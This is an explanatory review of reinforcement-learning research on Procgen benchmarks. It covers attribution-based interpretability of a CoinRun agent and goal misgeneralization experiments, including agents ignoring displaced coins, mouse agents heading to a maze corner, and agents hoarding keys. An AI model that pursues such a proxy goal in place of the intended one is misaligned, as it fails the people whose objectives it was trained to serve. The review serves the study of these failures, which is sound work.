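Procgen is still in use, and nobody has closed the gap between performance on 200 training levels and performance on new ones. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark to render sharper images. Their best PPO agent, an Impoola network with images 112 pixels wide, scored 0.674 on new levels, and their best with a standard IMPALA network scored 0.527. Most of their agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels. These figures are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results). The scores from 2020 and 2021 are out of date, but the best results have stayed at around two thirds of the achievable range since 2024, when Jesson and Jiang reported 0.70 by the same measure.

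Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects, including Maze and Heist, and made little difference in CoinRun. Some of what looked like poor generalization may therefore have been difficulty making out small details. A square in Maze is two and a half pixels wide at the usual resolution and about four and a half when the whole image is 112 pixels wide.

Averages also hide games where agents learn almost nothing that transfers. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalization and notes that methods long did little better than a random walk on them. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared trained agents with a random player on the same levels. After 8 million training steps, Heist agents finished about 29% of new levels, while the random player finished 32%. Other agents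 trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 out of 10 on their training levels but 3.00 on new ones, still no better than random play. Keshari's agents were weaker than usual, partly because they had less training, but the original Procgen results for Heist on the easy setting were also close to chance.

Test scores also depend on how an agent picks its actions. Keshari's Miner agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions according to their probabilities, but the same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. A random player scored 1.17. The drop is probably because an agent with no randomness can repeat the same failing move forever. The eleven published codebases Keshari checked that test on new levels all sample the actions of their PPO-style agents, but nine do so without any explicit setting.

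Procgen papers also differ in which levels they report scores on. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard protocol of training on 200 levels and testing on unseen ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses all sixteen games but reports scores on the 200 training levels, so those scores cannot show whether the agents overfit.

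### What a perfect score would leave open

An agent with no generalization gap could still have learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues note that reaching the end of the level and getting the coin are perfectly correlated on CoinRun's standard levels. Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator therefore cannot show which of the two it pursues.

The methods against overfitting do not favour the intended goal either. They train a network to ignore details specific to one level, and the rule "go right" does not depend on such details. Raileanu and Fergus, for example, describe two Ninja levels and say that an optimal agent should move right at the start of both. They also mention that the goal in Ninja is always to the right. An agent that had learned only to go right would pass their test of ignoring the background.

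Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks based purely on procedural generation are poorly suited to making progress on generalization. Researchers can tell an intended goal from a proxy goal only on a distinguishing level, where the two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports results from purpose-built environments with both distinguishing levels and levels where the goals call for the same behaviour. Agents that performed capably on the latter still pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing levels.

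## Reading and editing what a CoinRun agent sees

Scores on ordinary levels cannot show whether a CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin or just running right, but looking inside the network might. *Understanding RL Vision* was an early and unusually thorough attempt to do this. It identified which objects in the image raise or lower an agent's value estimate, named the features that respond to them, and checked the names by disabling two of the features.

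Their agent played the original CoinRun, with the velocity squares in the corner. It trained with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, nearly eight times as long as the agents in the first CoinRun paper.

### A network built for inspection

The researchers simplified the IMPALA network so that they could understand it. They removed the residual connections, which let information skip layers, and moved some of the processing from convolutional to dense layers. Using five convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to matter most. In the deeper network, the features that identify objects were spread over several layers and mixed with others that were harder to interpret. In the five-layer network, they were concentrated in the third layer, and all the main results come from that layer.

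A method that works on this network may therefore work less well on a standard Procgen agent. The smaller design can also be harder to train. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used a five-layer network of the same kind for Heist and reports that the network did not learn a successful policy until the number of training levels was unlimited.

The third layer represents the image as a 32 by 32 grid with 32 channels, or 32,768 activations. The rest of the network computes the value estimate from these activations alone.

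### Dividing the value estimate among the activations

Attribution divides an output among the activations that produced it. Here, a stands for the third layer's activations and F(a) for the value estimate that the later layers compute from them. A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of F, which is how fast the value estimate changes as that activation changes.

The simple method goes wrong when the slope varies. Suppose a coin channel raises the value estimate by 3 percentage points as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and further increases have no effect. If the activation is 2, the slope at that point is zero, so the method attributes none of the 3 points to the coin.

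Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses the average slope along a path instead. The path here starts with every activation at zero and scales them all up together until they reach their actual values. The attribution to activation i is

attributionᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(α·a) dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the example, the slope is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1.5. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives the coin its 3 points. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral by evaluating the slope at ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1.

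The attributions always add up to the change in value along the path. When α grows by a small amount dα, each activation grows by aᵢ·dα, and by the chain rule the value estimate changes by the sum of aᵢ · ∂F/∂aᵢ · dα over all the activations. Adding up these small changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole change, F(a) − F(0). The attributions contain exactly the same terms, except that they are first added up separately for each activation. Hence

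Σᵢ attributionᵢ = F(a) − F(0)

which is known as completeness.

F(0) is the value estimate when the third layer's activations are all zero. For an image classifier, researchers usually choose a starting point where the output is close to zero, such as a black image. In the CoinRun network, F(0) has the same order of magnitude as the average value estimate, so the attributions show roughly how the current image differs from a typical one. The researchers call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

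*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions computed along different paths add up to the same total, so completeness doesn't determine how that total is divided. For example, if F = a₁·a₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, the straight path gives each a credit of one half. If a₁ rises first and a₂ second, F stays at zero until a₂ starts to rise, so a₂ gets all the credit. The straight path has the advantage of treating the two activations alike, but an attribution still depends partly on the researcher's choice of path.

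### From channels to named features

Nobody can inspect 32,768 attributions for every image, so Hilton and colleagues grouped them. They sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play and arranged the attributions in a table with 32 columns, one for each channel, and a row for every position in every image. They then split the positive and negative parts into separate rows, because their grouping method, non-negative matrix factorization, doesn't allow negative entries. This method approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones, also without negative entries. One lists a handful of "directions", each a weighted mixture of channels, and the other gives the strength of each direction in each row.

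The directions lay close to single channels, so for this network the factorization mostly picked out the channels that matter. The researchers had also factorized the activations themselves, which gave recognizable features too, but many were scenery, such as steps and the ends of platforms. Attributions favour features that the value estimate depends on. In one example with four directions, the researchers labelled them buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right.

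A program collected the patches of game image where each direction was most active, and a person looked at them and wrote a label for that direction. Objects in CoinRun are more likely to appear in some parts of the image than in others. The character is always in the centre and the velocity squares are always in the top left, so one channel can respond to unrelated things in different places. The researchers therefore also collected the strongest examples separately for each position.

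For the coin feature, this second method showed coins in the right half of the image, the only half where they ever appear. It also showed a white square in the top left corner, which means the character is moving right at full speed, so "coin" is an incomplete name for this feature.

Labels based on the strongest examples have a more general weakness, because a person can recognize what activates a unit most and still not know what it does the rest of the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured this in image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, and asked which of two further images would activate it more. With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time when the two further images were also extremes. Their accuracy dropped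 sharply when those two images came from only slightly less extreme activations, at the 99th percentile. CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, which probably makes labelling easier, but its labels need the same caution.

### Why synthetic images did not help

Another way to label a channel is to generate an image that activates it strongly, by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels. This can produce recognizable textures and parts of objects in image classifiers, but in the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer.

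Hilton and colleagues tried several ways to fix this, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They shifted the image by varying amounts between steps, penalized extreme colours and tried other optimization targets. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with computer-generated artwork, and on images with added noise.

Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can tell a coin from a saw by a few pixels in a particular arrangement, since nothing else in the game has that arrangement. This shortcut works on game images but behaves unpredictably on the arbitrary images that the optimization passes through. The attributions fit this explanation because they are concentrated in very few places. In one image, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

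Example images are more helpful than synthetic ones in other networks too, though the gap is especially large in CoinRun. In every classifier for which Zimmermann and colleagues made synthetic images, natural examples helped people predict a unit's response better than the synthetic images did.

### Failures and false alarms

Using the labelled features, the researchers could replay an episode with coloured patches over the objects that were raising or lowering the value estimate. The trained agent fails on about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually see the reason in the failures they examined.

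In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The network has no memory, so the hidden saw no longer affected its output, and the agent steered too far to the right. When the saw reappeared, it was too late for the agent to avoid it. In another case, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box and onto an enemy. In a third, the platform the character was going to land on moved below the edge of the image, and the agent did not steer far enough to reach it. An unlucky random choice of action often contributed.

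These cases were hand-picked, and a person looking for an explanation in a replay will often find one, whether or not it is correct. The explanations here are plausible mainly because they involve simple facts, such as whether a saw was visible at the time.

To find errors that did not end in death, the researchers searched for time steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the critic had predicted. They found two moments when a feature responded to an absent object. In the first, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent certain of success would have a value of 95% about 51 steps from the coin and 98% about 20 steps from it, so the jump was equivalent to moving the coin about 30 steps closer.

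In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

### Blinding the agent to one kind of hazard

A label based on attribution could be plausible but wrong. To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that one feature no longer influenced anything downstream, then observed how the agent died in the game.

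Let v be the feature's direction, a list of 32 numbers, one per channel. The matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes from any set of 32 activations the part that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. With just two channels and v = (1, 1), for instance, the activations (5, 3) are the sum of (4, 4), which lies along v, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. P keeps only (1, −1). The researchers multiplied the weights of the fourth convolutional layer by P, so that this layer behaves as if the feature were always absent. Because each direction was close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as setting all the weights from that channel to zero. It needed no retraining.

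"Understanding RL Vision" edited one network to be blind to buzzsaws and another to be blind to enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. It also ran the unedited network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
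| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left deaths from other causes essentially unchanged. This is much better evidence for the label than a set of example images, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it. The other edit had a little less specific an effect, since deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. But enemies can turn round, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

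The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. An agent that could not see them at all would fail because of them on 32.20% of levels, while the edited agent did so on 12.76%. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the increase in failures that complete blindness would have caused. Repeating the procedure to remove more of the signal raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not reveal.

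This is the more important result for anyone hoping to use such tools to rule out a behaviour. The interface revealed a real buzzsaw detector but missed others, and only the invisible-buzzsaw test showed how much was missing.

### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers easily found interpretable features only in the third layer. That layer deals with the positions of objects, which are also what the CoinRun generator varies from level to level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the first layers seemed mostly to contain memorized arrangements of colours. The game also has only a few rules, and the later layers contained mixtures of object combinations that were hard to interpret.

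This led Hilton and colleagues to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually develop features people can interpret at some level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. The reason for the "only if" is that a network that sees little variety can overfit, relying on features that work only on its training levels and need not correspond to anything a person would recognize. The researchers are less confident about the "if" half, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

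To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged the eight features the interface found in each agent. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages. For the features, it also gives the lowest and highest of the four ratings (two agents, each rated by two people).

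| Training levels | New levels solved (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range of ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70–96 |

All the agents solved more than 99% of their training levels, so failure to learn the game does not explain the differences between them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through the episode, and the features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorized how many steps remained, much as Raileanu and Fergus later described in Ninja.

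The trend is large, but the measurement is weak. The raters were not told how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also found the work tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards showing a trend. The two raters sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater accepted about 53% of the features and the other about 9%. The researchers describe the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

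The scoring rule is another problem. A feature could score lower for giving weight to background objects, and relying on the background is also how these agents overfit. Some of the link between interpretability and generalization is therefore built into the definition of "interpretable".

The two measures also rise at different points. As the number of training levels grew from 100 to 1,000, the agents got better at new levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. Agents trained on 3,000 levels solved 90% of new levels, but the raters could make sense of only about a third of the features. Evidently an agent can generalize fairly well with features that people cannot interpret, at least by this method.

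### Later evidence on diversity

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on game-playing agents, but work on other networks bears on parts of the hypothesis. The closest parallel is a toy model from Anthropic. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into as few as two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each position in the list counts as one feature of the data.

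With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the hidden layer. These directions formed a regular polygon, while the directions for the underlying features looked disordered. With many examples, the network represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate number, it was hard to interpret in terms of either examples or features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that the switch happened once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, although the pattern was less clean in models with more hidden units.

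This supports the "only if" half of the hypothesis and suggests a mechanism for it. A network trained on too little data may be orderly, but its units correspond to individual training examples rather than to anything general. However, the model is far simpler than a CoinRun agent, and Henighan and colleagues leave open whether the explanation applies to real networks.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) compared language models trained on text of low and high diversity, and it also traced the damage from low diversity to the features. When the researchers froze the low-diversity model's features and retrained only its last layer on diverse data, performance barely improved. The high-diversity model performed perfectly even after they retrained its last layer on low-diversity data. The experiment measured generalization, so it does not show whether a person could interpret either set of features.

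The evidence for the "if" half is weaker. Zimmermann and colleagues tested pairs of image classifiers with the same design, one trained on about a million images and the other first trained on 400 million. The much larger dataset did not make individual units easier for people to understand. This is evidence against expecting ever more varied training to keep making networks easier to interpret. The hypothesis could still be true, because a million photographs may already be diverse enough, and the CoinRun ratings also levelled off after 30,000 levels.

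More variety can even make an agent's features less informative. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) trained agents to solve sliding-tile puzzles from pictures and tested how accurately a linear classifier could read the state of the puzzle from each agent's features. For a standard algorithm, accuracy was 100% when all the puzzles used one picture and 97.6% when they used five. Across the methods, accuracy fell further as the pool of pictures grew. However, variety in the pictures also made this task harder to learn, and features that a classifier can read are not necessarily readable by a person.

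### Why credit for the coin does not prove that the agent seeks it

In the CoinRun interface, coins usually receive positive attribution, but this pattern in ordinary levels cannot show that the agent's goal is to reach the coin.

Hilton and colleagues found attributions with the wrong sign. In one image, for example, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution right next to a negative one. Their best guess at the cause was collinearity, which means that inputs vary together so closely that their effects can't be separated using the data. The coin and the long wall are such a pair, because both appear at the end of every level.

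Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The researchers give these two examples, but the network could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin.

| Effect of coin | Effect of wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
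|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Training on ordinary levels tests only the column where the coin and the wall are both in view, and the three networks are identical in that column. They differ when the coin and the wall are separated. Attribution can reveal how a particular network has learned to split credit between the two, but that split may be an accident of training. The false alarm described earlier does not settle the matter either, because the yellow-brown shape that activated the coin feature was next to a wall.

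Even large and reliable positive attribution to the coin would not show that the agent is pursuing it, because the value estimate only predicts the reward that this particular agent will collect, given how it behaves. On ordinary levels, an agent that only runs right and dodges hazards is about to be rewarded when a coin is in view, so an accurate critic should raise its estimate. Positive attribution to the coin is therefore to be expected whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the wall behind it.

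Integrated gradients works for any of the network's outputs, and applying it to the policy would address the question more directly. But on ordinary levels the coin is always to the right, so an increase in the probability of "right" when a coin appears is again consistent with both goals.

The networks' behaviour supports this. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, their agents usually ran past it, and the network from *Understanding RL Vision* does the same. Langosco and colleagues also compared their critic's value estimates for images with and without a visible coin, at several stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. But their critic was part of a different network, trained on the Procgen version of the game, so the comparison does not show how much the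 coin contributed to the value estimates of the network from *Understanding RL Vision*.

*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes a project on whether tools like these could have predicted the failure. The obvious approach would be to compute attributions on images that contain a coin but no end wall, or an end wall but no coin. Another test would be to edit the weights. Both published edits removed hazards, but the same procedure could remove the coin feature. An agent that simply runs right would still bump into the coin on ordinary levels, so the edit would have to be tried on levels with the coin off to one side. If the agent took the same route there with and without the feature, that would be good evidence that the feature was not guiding it.

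## How moving the coin exposed agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues built CoinRun levels with the coin away from the end wall and ran ordinary trained agents on them. The forum user jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described the first results in a post titled *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. "Objective robustness failure" was the group's original name for goal misgeneralization. Safety researchers had often discussed the problem, but according to the post, nobody had yet demonstrated it. The conference paper followed in 2022 with further experiments, and CoinRun has since become a standard illustration of the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, uses this "well-known toy example" to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward.

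### The coin in a random place

The agents were typical of Procgen research, trained with PPO and an IMPALA network on 100,000 hard-mode levels for 200 million time steps. To test them, the researchers moved the coin from the end of the level to a random place that the character could reach.

Across several training runs, the agents kept their skills but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the agents trained on 100,000 levels, far more than they need to play new levels as well as familiar ones.

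Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels. They found the same failure over ten training runs, so it doesn't depend on PPO or on the agent being unable to remember a coin it has passed. Their recordings, *coinrun videos*, show the character dodge monsters, reach the end, and stay in the level until time runs out, earning no reward.

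### Coins the agent hits by accident

A character that runs through a level will often bump into a coin that lies on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained by the same recipe got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with displaced coins. That is only slightly better than the 55.50% achieved by a script that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

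Even the remaining 3.63 points may not come from seeking the coin. Unlike the script, the trained agent dodges saws, so it survives longer, covers more ground and passes more places where a coin might lie.

For a better comparison, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an equally skilled agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this, even when every training level had its coin at the end, which suggests that seeing the coin influenced them somewhat. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agents, the average reward over 1,000 episodes barely changed. Any attraction to the coin was therefore probably weak, and the agents Shah and colleagues tested may have had none.

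### Displacing the coin in 2% of training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some fraction of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much better at pursuing displaced coins, and larger fractions helped more. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, the user adamShimi read the plotted rates as a threefold drop in the share of episodes where the agent missed the coin and reached the end.

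So few levels probably suffice because, on the other 98%, an agent that heads for the coin does just as well as one that runs right, since the coin is at the end. On the 2%, running right often earns nothing, so the reward favours going for the coin, and no levels favour going for the wall instead.

The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common as the researchers displaced more coins. He guessed that a few displaced coins teach an agent to attempt something more complicated than running to the right before it is skilled enough to do it. No author replied in the thread, and the published paper doesn't discuss the increase.

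Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position instead of the share of levels with a displaced coin. When they placed coins at random in the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to get coins anywhere, including in the first 80%, where they had never encountered one. Positions varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the agents had trained with coins in only three horizontal positions. The agents had evidently learned something about coins themselves, rather than a slightly wider range of places to go.

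Both groups knew in advance that the coin's position was the feature to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with using more varied training as a remedy is that developers have to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter later.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes and then moving the object that marked the goal. Langosco and colleagues did this in the Maze experiment. They trained the agent on altered levels where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then tested it on the ordinary Procgen game, where the cheese can be anywhere. The mouse ignored the cheese and found its way to the top right corner.

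The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in ordinary mazes, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed reaching the cheese.

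The result contrasts with the CoinRun agents that needed coins in only the last fifth of the level. The two games and training setups differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but there are at least two reasons an agent might rely on location in the mazes. Cheese anywhere in a small region is close to the corner, so heading for the corner gets the mouse most of the way. The cheese is also tiny on the screen, so it may be harder to learn to recognize than a coin.

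### More keys than chests

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy goal and the intended goal matched perfectly during training. Matthew Barnett had proposed a game in 2019 in which they match only loosely. The player collects keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues built this game from Heist and called it Keys and Chests.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with three keys and six chests, for example, each key would be worth one reward, and a player looking for the next key would keep coming across chests. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys would be useless, and the player should open the chests as soon as it could.

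The trained agent instead went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game shows in the top right corner. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi, commenting on the forum post, suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would also explain much of the behaviour.

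The agent's return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels, but detours for spare keys can explain only part of the gap. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the value of the reward that follows by about 5%. Getting stuck beneath the displayed keys lowers the return far more, because the agent then leaves chests unopened. The agent's pursuit of those pictures is also some of the best evidence that it was guided by keys and not merely by a learned route through mazes.

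### The actor runs through the wall

In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to go to the right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, and either proxy would fit its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested both possibilities and found that the policy and the value function had learned different proxies.

The evidence about the critic comes from comparing its value estimates with and without a visible coin, across 950 images. The estimates were high at the end of the level either way. If the coin is not there, the agent has already passed it and will not usually go back, so the correct estimate is close to zero and a high one is clearly a mistake.

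To test what the actor had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the character touched the wall and fell once it had gone through. The critic had thus learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

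The researchers attribute this to different inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. The actor and critic also need different information. On an ordinary level, the correct value rises as the agent nears the coin, so the critic needs some sign of how much of the level is left, and the end wall provides one. The actor doesn't need one, because moving right is a good choice nearly everywhere. The two can still disagree after training because the agent doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions.

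The test shows that value estimates are an unreliable guide to what an agent will do, since anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from them would have predicted that it would stop at the wall. It does not show that training favoured running through walls, because successful training episodes ended at the coin and the space beyond the wall was therefore new to the agent.

### Whether the agent still recognizes coins

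An agent could run past a coin because it no longer recognizes the coin, or because recognizing it has no effect on the agent's actions. jbkjr and Langosco investigated this with the tools and published network from *Understanding RL Vision*. On levels with displaced coins, the coin generally received no positive attribution. Several features responded to images with coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco called the results somewhat inconclusive.

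Jacob Hilton, the lead author of *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed in the comments that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out problems with the analysis of its features. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, with its velocity squares, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, so the images differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. The group had also used the altered levels to choose which features to examine, so it could have overlooked a coin feature that was still present but had less effect on the value estimate. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effect on the altered ones.

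The published paper bases its case about the critic on the 950 images and on maps of which pixels affect the value estimate, not on that feature analysis. From the maps, the researchers conclude only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of 950 images also addresses adamShimi's question about whether the group had looked at more than the single episode shown in the post.

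Agents of the same design learned to go after coins when 2% of the training levels required it, so the failure is not due to a design that can't detect coins. It remains unsettled whether agents trained only on ordinary levels can tell a coin from its surroundings, but if they can, that ability has little effect on where they go.

### A definition based on agents and devices

To say that an agent acts competently towards the wrong goal, one needs a way to tell goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. Langosco and colleagues adapted a definition from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the record of what the agent did. On one, the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. On the other, it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d, with no goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is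 an average over all the possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward function and rule, before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward on the test levels is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). By the same calculation, the probability that the policy is pursuing a particular goal R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

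The researchers tried this out on a 20-by-20 grid. Every square that an agent could reach was a possible goal, and all were equally likely in advance. An agent usually took the shortest path to its goal but sometimes moved at random, and the calculation averaged over possible rates of random movement. A device's only input was whether the square ahead of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

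They generated four kinds of trajectory. In the first, the policy goes to the goal in its usual place. In the second, the goal has moved, but the policy still goes to the old place. In the third, the policy has memorized one route, starts somewhere else and moves at random until it meets that route. In the fourth, the policy finds the goal wherever it is. The table gives the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

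| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the two logarithms differ by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. With natural logarithms, the agent explanation makes the trajectory e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable as the device explanation does. If both explanations were equally likely at the outset, it is almost certain that the policy is an agent. Its reward is low because it went to the wrong square, so it meets both conditions. For the capability failure, the device explanation is about e³, or 20, times as good, which gives a probability of roughly 0.05 that the policy is an agent. (The published 0.0674 differs because the table rounds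 the logarithms.)

The test is modest because the researchers wrote rules to generate the trajectories instead of training networks. It shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly.

They did not apply the method to CoinRun, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The grid has four kinds of square and four moves, so only 4⁴ = 256 rules assign one move to each kind of square. A CoinRun device would have to assign an action to every possible 64-by-64 colour image, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all such rules. The number of possible reward functions is just as unmanageable, and it is hard to say in advance how plausible each one should be.

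The fairly simple rule "move right and jump when something is in the way" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour about as well as the goal of reaching the right-hand end does. Whether the CoinRun agent counts as an agent or a device would therefore depend largely on the prior probability the researcher gave that rule.

### A goal or a habit of moving right

The definition leaves open the objection that "goal" may be too strong a word for the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right. jbkjr and Langosco used the word in the sense of the "intentional stance", which means describing a system by the aims that best predict its behaviour. Shah and colleagues took their definition from the same idea. Langosco and colleagues also state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network runs its own internal search for ways to achieve an objective.

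Even so, an agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end should behave differently from one with a habit of moving right. A level where the only route to that end first led left would be a good test. An agent with only the habit would press against the obstacle, while one seeking the end would turn round. Neither group reports trying this, but the permeable wall is some evidence for a habit, since the agent kept moving right after it had reached what looked like its destination. "Goal" is still a fair description in one respect, because the trained agents choose different actions for different hazards, all of which get them further right. This is why they do far better than an agent that sees nothing, which can complete about half of CoinRun's levels by running and jumping.

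The maze is much better evidence that the agents pursue a goal. A mouse heading for the top right corner often has to go left or down, and a habit of moving up and right would get it stuck at the first dead end. The agents reached the corner in mazes they had never encountered, so they had learned to head for a particular place and could vary their route to get there.

The forum post had called both cases "action space proxies", meaning simple patterns of movement that stand in for the reward. In his comment, adamShimi objected that finding the top right corner of a maze seemed significantly more complex than always moving right. The published paper separates the two, listing CoinRun's actor as an example of a directional proxy and the maze agent as an example of a location proxy. That seems the right way to describe the evidence, and it means that the word "goal" adds least in CoinRun, the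 most famous of these experiments.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger notion of a goal, the internally represented goal. This can be an explicitly learned model of reward or something less explicit in the network that plays a similar role, so even an agent that doesn't plan ahead could have one. Showing that an agent has such a goal would take evidence from inside the network, because behaviour on altered levels cannot establish it.

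Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning that its network can learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. The CoinRun agents probably meet this requirement, since reaching a moved coin takes the same running and jumping they already do, but neither group reports training the agents further to check.

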